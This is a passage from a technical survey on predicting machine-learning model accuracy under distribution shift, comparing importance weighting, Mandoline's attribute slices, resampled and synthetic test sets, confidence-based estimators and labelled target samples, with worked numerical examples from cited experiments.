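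*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used another benchmark as the target instead of real use. The researchers predicted four CodeLlama models' average scores on 992 coding tasks from two collections using 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, and vice versa. They represented each prompt by 768 numbers from a language model, fitted a separate neural density model to each set, and clipped the resulting weights. The average error was 1.1 points for CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to reference code. For the share of tasks solved on the first attempt, which they tested on only one model, the error was about 2 points whichever set was the target.

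These errors are small, but there may have been little shift to correct. Shi and colleagues also tested linear regression. Its CodeBLEU errors averaged 1.7 points, and swapping the two sets reversed their sign without changing their size. Predicting the source set's unweighted average for the target would produce exactly this pattern, which suggests that the two sets' averages differed by less than 4 points for every model. The errors for first-attempt success, −2.2 and +2.1 points, are also nearly equal and opposite, so the weights may have corrected almost nothing. The choice of density model mattered far more, since computing the weights with Gaussian mixtures raised the average CodeBLEU error to about 30 points.

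*Fisher Random Walk* (2025) shows the role of overlap more clearly. It compares language models on medical questions. It first reduces the dimension of the questions' embeddings, then reweights questions on clinical knowledge to stand in for other topics. For college medicine, the reweighted comparisons closely matched those made directly on college medicine questions. For medical genetics, which overlapped less with clinical knowledge, the two sets of comparisons differed noticeably.

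Prompt representations usually have hundreds of dimensions, so the 300-feature problem applies to them too. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a classifier on representations with 384 to 1,024 dimensions and warns that the weights can become highly unbalanced when the shift is large. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) instead uses a small classifier with a few inputs, including the lengths of the prompt and response and summary statistics of a factuality score. Both papers use the weights to calibrate how much to trust a model's answers, not to estimate its accuracy.

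## Weighting on a few chosen attributes: the Mandoline experiments on images and text

Weights that depend on hundreds of features are hard to learn and leave a small effective sample size. To address this, Chen and colleagues proposed Mandoline, in which a person names a few yes-or-no attributes that have probably changed and the weights depend only on those. Their experiments on real images and text compare Mandoline with no weighting and with the standard ways of learning weights, so they also show how well the standard methods work.

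### Attributes that shift and matter

A slicing function returns yes or no for each input. It can be a metadata field, such as whether an annotator marked a photograph as blurry, or a short program, such as one that checks for the word "not" as a rough sign of negation. Language models can now do this sorting cheaply. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) estimates that sorting 6,000 online comments by one attribute costs between $0.26 and $9.56 with a language model, compared with $432 with crowdworkers.

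Chen and colleagues divide the properties of an input into four groups.

| Group | Shifts between source and target? | Affects performance? | What Mandoline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, known to the user | yes | yes | weights on it |
| h, hidden from the user | yes | yes | misses it |
| a | yes | no | ignores it |
| b | no | possibly | ignores it |

Mandoline proves that weighting on g and h together gives an estimate that is correct on average. Group a can be left out because it is unrelated to performance, and group b because its distribution doesn't change once the other properties are known.

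The algorithm uses one part of the labelled source cases to learn the weights and the other to estimate performance. The logarithm of a case's weight is a sum of terms, one for each attribute and one for each pair of attributes that the user has marked as related. The algorithm chooses these terms so that each attribute and each marked pair is as common in the weighted source as in the target. With a single attribute, this is the calculation from the day and night example.

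Ignoring h causes bias, and the error bound shows what the user gets in return. With probability at least 1 − ε, the error is at most

(shift in h) + (uncorrected mistakes in the slicing functions) + M(c + 1) · √(ln(4/ε)/n).

The shift in h is the difference between its source and target distributions among cases with the same g, averaged over the target. M is the largest weight, c is a constant that depends on the source and the loss, and n is the number of source cases. Weights on a few yes-or-no attributes always have an upper limit, which weights on the full inputs may lack. But adding attributes to reduce the bias can also raise the largest weight. If independent attributes each go from 50% to 70%, as in the coin example, 500 cases have an effective sample size of about 150 with eight attributes and far below one with a hundred attributes.

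### One irrelevant feature

Support shift in a single irrelevant feature can reduce the importance-weighted estimate to zero, as Chen and colleagues show in a two-feature example. They also tested a milder version with 10,000 simulated cases from each distribution. One relevant attribute was present in 75% of source cases and 25% of target cases. They added a spurious feature that was 1 for every target case but for only a small share p of source cases, and learned the weights with a classifier.

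As p fell, the error of the weighted estimate rose until it exceeded the error from ignoring the shift. True weights would have had the same problem. Weighting on the relevant attribute alone leaves an effective sample size of about 4,300. But if p is one in a thousand, only about ten source cases have the spurious feature, and weighting on it too reduces the effective sample size to about four. Mandoline ignored the feature, and its error was 1% of the gap between source and target.

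A classifier can do better when no source case has the feature, because every source case then gets the same penalty for lacking it, and that penalty cancels when the weights are self-normalised. Learned weights are most dangerous when a few source cases have the feature, because those cases receive nearly all the weight.

Features that don't shift can also make the estimate worse when the weights are learned. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 source and 10,000 target cases and added columns of noise with the same distribution in both. Classifier weights still worked with a few noise columns, but once there were about as many of these columns as source cases, the weighted estimate was as bad as the unweighted one or worse.

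### Blurry faces

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Chen and colleagues used a third of them to train networks that classify faces as male or female. They put 80% of the remaining blurry photographs into the target and added enough sharp ones to make the target 30% blurry. The rest became the source, which was about 1% blurry. Their larger network, ResNet-50, correctly classified 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones, so its accuracy fell from 97.4% in the source to 95.6% in the target.

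The table gives the average error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points. The standard methods used features from neural networks, and Mandoline used the blur label. The last column is for a text task, described below.

| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.96 | 1.74 | 1.62 |
| Classifier weights | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.25 |
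| Least-squares fitting | 1.97 | 1.76 | 0.39 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Standard reweighting worked on CelebA when a classifier estimated the weights, removing about 70% of the error. Kernel mean matching and least-squares fitting did not reduce the error. Both need so much memory that Chen and colleagues ran them on random samples of 10,000 images each from the source and target sets. The sampling was not the main reason they failed, since kernel mean matching with the same limit cut its average error over six networks from 1.86 to 0.59 points when it used the blur label instead of network features.

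The comparison favours Mandoline because the researchers created the shift with the same blur label Mandoline then used. A real increase in blur would be harder to correct because people disagree about which photographs are blurry. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two annotators independently labelled 1,000 CelebA photographs and disagreed about blur on 118, although CelebA marks only about 5% of its images as blurry.

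The day and night example shows why such mistakes matter. Suppose a program flags every night image as night, but also flags 5% of day images. Nearly half of the flagged source images are then day images, on which the model is more accurate. If its true accuracy is 95% by day and 60% at night, weighting on the flag gives an estimate of 86% in a large sample, although the true target accuracy is 77.5%.

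Mandoline lets users state how often each slicing function is wrong and corrects the weights accordingly. This correction reduced the error in simulations with two attributes, but it would not help here. The corrected weight of a flagged image is an average over true night images and false alarms, and it equals the uncorrected weight of 5.4. With one attribute, the correction can change the weights only if the slicing function's error rates differ between source and target. Chen and colleagues ran their main image and text experiments without the correction.

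### The same shift with 500 test images

Mandoline's error of 0.16 points also depended on a very large source. *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018) gives a ratio of one blurry image to 18 sharp ones in CelebA, and *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) implies a similar share, about 5%. The source must therefore have contained roughly 116,000 images, about 1,400 of them blurry. The blurry images contribute a standard error of 0.3 × √(0.91 × 0.09/1,400), or 0.2 points, so sampling noise alone would produce errors of this size.

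A test set of 500 images from the same source would contain about five blurry ones. Each blurry image has a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and each sharp image has a weight of 0.70/0.99 = 0.707. The effective sample size is

500² / (5 × 30² + 495 × 0.707²) = 250,000 / 4,748 = 53.

The blurry images alone add a standard error of 0.3 × √(0.91 × 0.09/5), or 3.8 points, while the drop being measured is under two points. The sharp images raise the total only to 3.9 points. With five blurry images, only a few results are possible. In the table, the model is assumed to get exactly 97.5% of the sharp images right.

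| Blurry images right | Chance | Estimated target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 31% | 92.3% |
| 3 or fewer | 7% | 86.3% or lower |

None of these estimates is within 2.5 points of the true 95.6%. The most likely one is higher than the source accuracy of 97.4%, so an evaluator would usually conclude that blur makes the model slightly better. The unweighted accuracy would be more accurate, with a typical error of 2.0 points. Weighting starts to beat it only at about 2,000 images, and an evaluator would need around 8,400 to reduce the weighted estimate's standard error to half the drop in accuracy. A plain sample of 28 labelled target images would be as precise as the 500 weighted source images.

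This calculation uses the right attribute, a perfect label and exact weights. Choosing attributes well makes the weights easier to learn and avoids correcting for irrelevant shifts, but it can't make up for having only five blurry images.

### Toxic comments

Standard weights did best on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identity groups, such as women or men. For each of the 256 possible combinations of these groups, Chen and colleagues drew a random fraction between 0 and 1 and kept that share of the matching test comments. They did this three times to make three targets, and used the 45,180 validation comments as the source. The model was a version of the language model BERT.

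Unweighted accuracy was off by 0.9 points on two targets and by 3.0 on the third. Classifier weights, the standard method, clearly worked here, with errors of at most 0.08 points. The setting was favourable because removing comments from a data set can't produce extreme weights unless nearly all of them are removed. A combination's weight is the share of its comments that are kept divided by the share of all comments that are kept, so if half of all comments remain, no weight exceeds 2. It also helped that the source was large and that the language model's features probably encode which groups a comment mentions.

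Mandoline's average error of 0.12 points is not meaningfully worse than the 0.03 points for classifier weights, because sampling noise in the validation set alone is about 0.12 points. Replacing the identity labels with searches for keywords such as "male", "man" or "men" left Mandoline's error almost unchanged at 0.10 points. The searches matched the labels well, with an average F1-score of 0.9.

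### Sentence pairs from a new dataset

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI contains such pairs from a single genre, and MNLI covers several genres. Chen and colleagues predicted the accuracy of eight publicly available models on 9,815 MNLI pairs from their results on 10,000 SNLI pairs. No single attribute describes this shift, so the slicing functions recorded the model's answer and which of six ranges its uncertainty fell into.

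The table gives the average error over the eight models, with the largest error in brackets. Binary accuracy treats contradiction and "neither" as one answer. The row for slice frequencies comes from Chen and colleagues' appendix. This method divides the frequency of each combination of attributes in the target by its frequency in the source.

| Method | Three-way accuracy | Binary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
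| No weights | 6.2 (15.6) | 3.0 (9.3) |
| Classifier weights | 5.5 (17.9) | 3.7 (9.8) |
| Kernel mean matching | 5.7 (14.6) | 3.3 (8.7) |
| Least-squares fitting | 6.4 (16.0) | 3.7 (9.1) |
| Slice frequencies | 3.5 (5.9) | 1.6 (2.7) |
| Mandoline | 3.6 (5.9) | 1.6 (2.7) |

Standard reweighting was close to useless here, and on binary accuracy every standard method did worse than no weighting. Classifier weights raised the estimated three-way accuracy of all eight models, although three of the models were less accurate on MNLI. For one BERT model trained on SNLI, the weights raised the estimate from 89.5% to 91.8%, but the model's true MNLI accuracy was 73.9%. Mandoline's estimate for that model was 79.9%.

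Plain slice frequencies did as well as Mandoline's algorithm, so the gain came from the attributes. But the attributes were not always enough, since classifier weights and least-squares fitting on the same nine slices had average errors of 6.3 and 6.4 points on three-way accuracy, no better than ignoring the shift. Mandoline's algorithm may be more useful with many attributes, when most combinations are too rare to count reliably.

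Mandoline also underestimated large changes. Four models were 6 to 8 points more accurate on MNLI than on SNLI, but Mandoline predicted gains of only 1.0 to 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues report that its ranking of the models agreed well with the true ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.79 (1 means identical rankings and −1 opposite ones). The published accuracies give 0.79 for binary accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the unweighted estimates. On three-way accuracy, Mandoline and the unweighted estimates both have a correlation of 0.50, mainly because both rank the SNLI-trained BERT model well above its true position of last.

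Differences in labelling could explain part of the remaining error. If the annotators of two datasets used different criteria to separate contradiction from "neither", the same pair of sentences could have a different correct answer in each dataset, and no choice of attributes would fix that. Merging the two answers halved the unweighted error, which is consistent with this explanation. But the error could also have fallen because every model's binary accuracy is closer to 100%, which leaves less room for error.

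Chen and colleagues used the same kind of slices to predict the accuracy of three film-review classifiers on other text. The predictions' average error ranged from 0.2 points on Amazon reviews to 4.7 on Twitter messages, where accuracy fell by as much as 23 points. These are good results for slices that can be made without knowledge of the subject.

### When the chosen attributes miss the shift

The hardest test used HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs written to catch models that rely on shared words. In every pair, all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, and half the pairs are not entailments. SNLI also has pairs with this overlap, but only 1.7% of them are not entailments, so a model can do well on them by always answering "entailment". Chen and colleagues moved 300 HANS pairs into the SNLI source, used the rest as the target, and added slicing functions in steps.

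| Slicing functions | Average error |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 16.9 points |
| + rough signs of non-entailment | 11.8 points |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 points |
| + the model's uncertainty | 5.9 points |
| + output of a source-or-target classifier | 0.6 points |

Overlap was an obvious attribute to choose because it was the main difference between the datasets, but the estimate was still off by 17 points. Weighting on an attribute works only if the model is equally accurate, in source and target, on cases that share that attribute. Here, overlapping pairs were almost all entailments in the source but only half were in the target. Without target labels, an evaluator would not have known that the first four estimates were wrong, or when to stop adding slices.

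The final drop to 0.6 points came from adding the classifier, a fine-tuned BERT model that perfectly separated the 300 HANS pairs from the SNLI pairs, so the weight could move to those 300. These pairs are labelled cases from the target, so anyone who has them can average the model's scores on them, with a standard error of at most √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points. An average error of 0.6 points is smaller than such a sample would usually give, so luck may have played a part. The best estimate without the classifier was still off by about six points, so the result mostly shows the value of a few hundred target labels.

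### Later tests

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) tested a reduced version of Mandoline, with the model's confidence as the only attribute, on a wide range of image and text data. With calibrated confidence, Mandoline's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.3 points on Amazon reviews, 6.5 on new photographs for the large image collection ImageNet, and 10.8 on CivilComments. Predicting accuracy directly from a confidence threshold gave smaller errors.

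Four of the image datasets show the effect of support shift. When the target contained the same kinds of object as the source, such as the same breeds of dog, the weighted estimate was off by 11 to 17 points on average. When it contained new kinds, the error was 22 to 32 points. The other methods also did much worse on new kinds. The paper gives no figures for unweighted accuracy, so we can't tell whether weighting on confidence was better than not weighting. Confidence was also the only attribute used, which makes this a weak version of a method that relies on choosing attributes well.

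*Entropic Projection Alignment* provides a fairer test, although it doesn't list Mandoline among its comparisons. It looks for the most nearly equal weights that match chosen statistics of the target, which leads to the same optimisation problem that Mandoline solves when Mandoline's slicing functions are error-free. It divides each feature and the model's prediction into ten ranges and matches how common each range is, rather than relying on a person to supply attributes.

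The researchers created 292 shifts in three tabular datasets by splitting the data on one feature at a time and keeping only a tenth of one side in the source. In the shifts that raised the model's error most, by 11 to 21 points, this method's estimates were off by 0.9 points on average, compared with 2.6 for classifier weights and 11.1 for kernel mean matching. It also wrongly flagged only 6% of harmless shifts as harmful, compared with 17% for classifier weights. But it missed almost a quarter of the harmful shifts, about as many as classifier weights. On census data from different states and years, when the model's error rose by 24 to 34 points, this method's estimates were off by 5.5 points, compared with 16.7 for classifier weights.

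These results support weighting on coarse attributes instead of full density ratios, and they suggest that software can choose the attributes for tabular data. Even with automatically chosen attributes, the labels must still behave the same way in source and target. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) simulates a new COVID-19 variant that is more dangerous to older people. The source and target have the same mix of ages, but the share of positive tests rises from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. The accuracy of a model that predicts test results falls by 15.5 points.

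An expert would choose to weight on age, but the age mix hasn't changed, so every weight would be 1 and the estimate would show no drop. KLIEP, which learned weights from all the features, predicted a drop of 1.6 points. The paper's own method, which assumes that the labels can shift along with a few features, predicted a drop of 16.7 points. This method depends on that assumption being right, just as reweighting depends on covariate shift.

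Leest and colleagues found the same dependence in their music-streaming example. Optimal transport, a method that matches each target case to a labelled source case and uses that case's label, assumes that a shift changes the recorded features but not the outcomes. Its estimate of the F1-score was off by 0.05 under the broken data pipeline, where reweighting did badly. When the mix of users really changed, it was off by 0.41, while reweighting did well.

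## Resampled and synthetic test sets for tabular data: repeated cases and what might replace them

Some evaluators build a new test set by drawing cases from the old one with probability proportional to their weights, putting each case back before the next draw. The new set has roughly the target's mix of cases, so standard software can process it without using the weights. This is useful for statistics that aren't averages of case-by-case scores, such as a test of whether two variables are independent. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to work by Rubin in 1987.

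### A hundred copies of each night image

Suppose an evaluator expands the day and night test set to 1,000 images by copying each image in proportion to its weight. The five night images have half the total weight, so each gets about 100 copies, while each day image gets about five. The accuracy on the new set is about 77%, the same as the weighted estimate. Software that treats the 1,000 images as independent will report a standard error of √(0.774 × 0.226/1,000), or 1.3 points. The true standard error is about 11 points, because the night accuracy still depends on five images.

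The 1.3 points measure only how much one resample of these 100 images would differ from another. Drawing 10,000 images from the same 100 would reduce this to 0.4 points without adding any information.

An evaluator who records which original each row copies can correct this. With each original's number of copies as its weight, the effective sample size is again

1,000² / (5 × 100² + 95 × 5.26²) = 19.

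Treating all copies of an image as a single unit also raises the standard error to about 12 points.

Even small resamples can contain repeated cases. Two draws pick the same case with probability 1/n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size of the weights, so a resample of m cases contains m(m − 1)/(2n_eff) matching pairs on average. With an effective sample size of 19, that is about 0.5 pairs for five draws, 2.4 for ten and 26,000 for a thousand.

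Thams and colleagues prove a related limit for hypothesis tests. Their method draws distinct cases and runs an ordinary test on them. For the test to keep its guarantees as the data grow, the weights must have a finite second moment and the resample must grow more slowly than √n. They show that this growth limit is necessary for any way of resampling. √n is only 10 for 100 cases and 100 for 10,000, though the limit doesn't give an exact resample size for a particular data set.

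### Rejection sampling keeps ten images

Rejection sampling avoids copies by considering each case once and keeping it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. In the day and night example, this keeps every night image and 5.3% of the day images, or about ten images. The usual formula gives a standard error of 13 points for ten images, which is a fair measure of their precision. The weighted estimate has a slightly smaller standard error, 11 points, because it uses all 95 day images.

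On average, rejection sampling keeps n divided by the largest possible weight. This can't exceed n divided by the average squared weight, because that average is never greater than the largest weight. In the example of a hundred binary attributes, the largest weight is 1.4^100, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, so a test set of 500 would almost certainly lose every case. For the shifted normal distributions, the weights have no upper limit, so exact rejection sampling is impossible. Using the largest weight in the sample instead guarantees that at least one case is kept, but the cases kept no longer follow the target distribution exactly.

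### Synthetic rows in place of repeated ones

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose replacing repeated cases with synthetic ones. Their method, 3S Testing, trains a generator on the real test set. They use CTGAN, which trains one neural network to produce table rows and another to tell those rows from real ones. The evaluator then chooses which features shift, draws new values for them from the target distribution, and has the generator fill in the other features and the label. The model's accuracy on these rows is the estimate.

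The method assumes that the shift does not change the distribution of the rest of the row, including the label, given the shifted features. Weighting on those features alone requires the same assumption, as does Mandoline.

The first shift experiment changed the distribution of one feature at a time in five datasets: incomes from a census (Adult), survival of seriously ill hospital patients (Support), applications for bank accounts (Bank), drug use and personality (Drug), and deaths among American prostate cancer patients (SEER). A much larger set of unseen real rows served as ground truth. The paper's experiments on small subgroups used 8,400 rows to train the model, 2,100 to test it and 19,600 as ground truth.

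The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points. The middle column comes from a simple baseline that applies the shift to the feature's values in the real rows.

| Dataset | Synthetic rows | Shifted real rows | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Support | 2.0 | 19.3 | 25.1 |
| Bank | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Drug | 5.6 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| SEER | 2.7 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

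Synthetic rows did best on every dataset, and rejection sampling did worst. But the "rejection sampling" described in the paper's Appendix B is really the copying method. It draws rows at random and accepts or rejects each one until the new set reaches a chosen size, so the same row can enter many times. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the result is effectively an importance-weighted estimate. They compute the weights from a smoothed density estimate of the shifted features only. They don't report how many different rows were accepted, so readers can't check how much of the error came from having too few different rows.

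Scarcity is unlikely to explain all of the error. Rejection sampling's estimates were off by 18 to 24 points even for the smallest shifts, which kept the feature's mean between its original quartiles. For a normally distributed feature, such a shift is at most 0.67 standard deviations, and the second moment of the weights is at most 1.58. A test set of 2,100 rows would then have an effective sample size of at least 1,300 and a standard error of one or two points. Real features can be skewed, with outliers that get large weights, but the errors hardly depended on the size of the shift. This suggests that the density estimate, or some other part of the procedure, also went wrong.

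The ground truth for these shifts came from applying the same resampling procedure to the large sample. This procedure could also fail there for big shifts. If a normally distributed feature moves by three standard deviations, even 19,600 rows have an effective sample size of about two. But noise in the ground truth would raise the errors of all three methods, so the low errors for synthetic rows suggest there was little noise.

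### From American to British patients

In another experiment, which used a real change of setting, van Breugel and colleagues trained models on American prostate cancer patients to predict death, then estimated the models' accuracy on British patients. Both 3S Testing and rejection sampling used the British distribution of up to four features: age, the blood marker PSA, treatment and cancer stage. The estimates were compared with the models' actual accuracy on 2,000 British patients with known outcomes, which is much better evidence than accuracy on a resampled test set. They repeated the comparison with Covid-19 patients from the south and north of Brazil.

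An error of 0.01 in the table is one percentage point of accuracy. The range covers the seven models listed in the British comparison.

| Method | Mean error, US to UK | Range over models | Mean error, Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3S Testing | 0.023 | 0.009–0.051 | 0.045 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.180 | 0.014–0.373 | 0.142 |
| DOC | 0.201 | 0.116–0.223 | 0.163 |
| Importance reweighting | 0.215 | 0.126–0.278 | 0.178 |
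| ATC | 0.249 | 0.140–0.369 | 0.190 |
| No adjustment | 0.258 | 0.170–0.346 | 0.226 |

ATC and DOC predict accuracy from the model's confidence. Van Breugel and colleagues cite Mandoline for importance reweighting but don't list the attributes they used, and Mandoline's results depend heavily on the choice of attributes.

Rejection sampling was almost exactly right for a neural network (error 0.014) but very wrong for a random forest (0.373). Errors can vary this much when a few repeated rows dominate the estimate, because a model's score then depends on whether it happens to get those rows right. Rejection sampling was still more accurate than no adjustment for six of the seven models.

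The comparison is less clear partly because the researchers selected equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived in each country, although 94% of the American patients had survived. If the two countries had different death rates, this selection changes the relation between features and outcomes more in one country than in the other, which breaks the covariate shift assumption.

The unadjusted errors are also surprisingly uneven. In Brazil, the estimated accuracy was off by 0.394 for a decision tree and 0.373 for a random forest, but by only 0.052 for logistic regression. A change of patients should not normally affect models so differently. Scoring the models on their training rows would produce this pattern, because flexible models can memorise those rows. The paper calls the source rows a test set, so that may not be the explanation, but some of the error that 3S Testing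 removed may not have come from the shift.

3S Testing also had a clear failure. Its estimate for the neural network in Brazil was off by 0.178, compared with 0.033 for ATC.

### What a generator can add

A generator trained on the test set has no information beyond what that set contains, as van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge. It can still reduce the variance of an estimate by assuming that similar cases behave alike. If the generator has learned from thousands of patients how cancer stage relates to survival, it can apply that relation to the few patients over 85. This helps if the relation is about the same in that group, but otherwise introduces bias.

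The day and night example shows the trade-off. Suppose a generator has only five night images to learn from, so its synthetic night images partly resemble day images. Assume the model's accuracy on the synthetic images equals its average accuracy over the five real night images and ten typical day images. The model's true accuracy on day images is 95%. The table gives the typical error of each estimate of the target accuracy, combining bias and standard error.

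| True night accuracy | True target accuracy | Weighting | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 6.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 60% | 77.5% | 11.0 points | 12.4 points |

The generator halves the error when night images are nearly as easy as day images. When night images are much harder, its estimate averages 89%, almost 12 points too high. Generating a million images would reduce the reported standard error to almost zero but leave that bias unchanged. The five real night images can't reliably show which row applies.

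A comparison by van Breugel and colleagues on the Adult data fits this account. They estimated a gradient boosting model's accuracy for five racial groups, using either real test rows or synthetic ones. In this version, they trained the generator on the model's larger training set.

| Group's share of the data | Error with real rows | Error with synthetic rows |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1.2 points | 7.4 points |
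| 9% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 3% | 4.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 1% | 6.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 7.7 points | 2.2 points |

Synthetic rows did better in the three smallest groups and worse in the two largest. This is useful evidence for the method, since evaluators mainly need help with small groups. But the results also show a bias of about seven points in the large groups, where there was plenty of data to learn from.

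The accuracy estimates depend heavily on the choice of generator. When van Breugel and colleagues trained generators on the test set, CTGAN's estimates were off by at most 3 points for four of the five groups and by 17.6 points for the 9% group. A normalising flow, another kind of generator, was off by 16 to 27 points, and a variational autoencoder by 24 to 38. The researchers chose CTGAN because its rows were closest to held-out real data on a standard measure of distance. But the normalising flow scored only slightly worse on such measures, so small differences in them can accompany large differences in the accuracy estimates. *Position*, a later paper by Räisä and two of the same researchers, van Breugel and van der Schaar, argues that all current measures of synthetic data's fidelity and diversity are flawed.

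To show uncertainty, 3S Testing can train several generators and report how much their estimates vary. With five or ten generators, the resulting intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals and contained the true accuracy more often. However, generators of the same type trained on the same rows may all make the same mistake, which wouldn't show up in the variation between their estimates.

van Breugel and colleagues list several limits. The method adds nothing when real data are plentiful, and generators are most likely to go wrong where rows are few. For groups of fewer than ten rows, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and the researchers advise collecting more data. The user must also know which features have shifted. In the British comparison, matching age alone gave a poor estimate, which improved as they added the other three features.

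### Later tests of synthetic data

In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic rows without distribution shift. They relate the gap between a model's error on synthetic data and its error on real data to how differently the model performs on synthetic and real cases in the same small region. A better generator narrows this gap, but measuring it requires labelled real cases.

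In their experiments, plain CTGAN rows matched the error rate of logistic regression on Adult to three decimal places and were off by at most 2.7 points for seven other models. On a bank marketing dataset, they overstated every model's error rate by 8 to 15 points. These generators were trained on 70% of the full dataset, far more data than an evaluator with a small test set would have. Training settings also mattered. For one linear model on the bank data, the CTGAN estimate was off by 11.3 points in one experiment and by 1.2 in another.

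Hoang Thanh and colleagues propose selecting synthetic rows near the labelled real ones to get a high but valid lower bound on the error rate. Across the three datasets, their bounds were 0.1 to 4.5 points below the true error rate. Bootstrapping the real test set usually did much worse, but the comparison was unfair to it because the 500 test rows contained 40% minority-class cases regardless of the class's true share, and the bootstrap did not correct for this.

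Generated data can also be too easy. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained image classifiers on the output of text-to-image generators. A classifier trained on images from one version of Stable Diffusion scored 97.6% on new images from the same generator and 15.0% on real ones. 3S Testing is a less extreme case because it evaluates models trained on real data. But if a generator separates the classes more cleanly than real data does, a test on its output will overstate the accuracy of any model that has learned roughly the same boundary between them.

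*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) is more favourable to synthetic data and recommends synthetic scenes for testing detectors under rare or dangerous conditions. Such tests can show which conditions detectors handle badly, even if the estimated accuracy is wrong. However, *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) says that when synthetic data can safely extrapolate to a new population is an open problem.

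Checking a generator requires real cases that it wasn't trained on. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) splits the real data in half, trains the generator on one half and checks whether the synthetic minority cases lie closest to minority cases in the other half. Checks that reused the generator's training data understated the share of invalid cases in 96–99% of comparisons. If the population has shifted, the held-out cases should come from the target population. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) argues that representative labelled target cases are also needed to show that synthetic training data has worked.

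### Predicting accuracy from confidence

Another approach estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence on unlabelled target cases, without weights or generated cases. Most classifiers give a probability for their chosen answer. If these probabilities are well calibrated, a model with an average confidence of 80% on the target cases is right on about 80% of them.

Raw probabilities are often too high, and the two methods in the table above correct them in different ways. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) checks whether each probability is above a threshold. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also does this. It sets the threshold on labelled source cases so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate there, then takes the share of target cases below the same threshold as the estimated error rate. In the day and night test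 set, the model made seven mistakes in 100, so the threshold would lie just above the seventh-lowest confidence. If 23% of target images fell below it, the estimated accuracy would be 77%.

Difference of confidences (DOC) estimates a model's accuracy on the target data from the drop in its average confidence. The simplest version subtracts that drop from the source accuracy, so if accuracy is 93% in the source and average confidence falls by 11 points in the target, the estimate is 82%. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes a fuller version, in which a regression learns how changes in confidence translate into changes in accuracy.

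Both methods weight all cases equally, so they avoid the variance problem of reweighting. However, they assume that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way in both settings. If the model is as confident at night as by day, only 7% of target images will fall below the ATC threshold, so ATC will estimate 93% accuracy when the true accuracy is 77.5%.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that detectors tend to become overconfident when conditions change. It also says that ATC needs covariate shift, but covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Suppose a model is 90% confident about many day images and many night images, but is right on 95% of those day images and 60% of those night images. Changing the mix of day and night images then changes the accuracy at that confidence level, even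 though the probability of each label given the image stays the same. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods fail to keep confidence matched to accuracy under shift.

Unequal class sizes also make accuracy harder to estimate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction for all classes can correct the overall accuracy estimate while making the estimates for individual classes worse. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately and combines several confidence scores. Over six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on image segmentation, compared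 with earlier methods. It still calibrates on source labels, so it can't detect when the same confidence score corresponds to a different accuracy in the target data.

### Labelling some target cases

A random sample of labelled target cases avoids these assumptions. For a model with a true accuracy of 77.5%, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 5.9 points with 50 cases, 4.2 with 100 and 2.1 with 400. These figures don't depend on how many features have shifted, how far they have shifted or whether the relationship between features and labels has changed.

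*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should include the right one at a chosen rate for each class. If the shift can take any form, source labels and unlabelled target inputs aren't enough to build useful sets, but a labelled target sample is. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

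Prediction-powered inference makes these labels go further by combining them with predictions for a large unlabelled sample. Let z be 1 if the model is right on a case and 0 if it is wrong, and let g be a prediction of z, such as the model's confidence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

λ · (average of g over the unlabelled cases) + (average of z − λg over the labelled cases),

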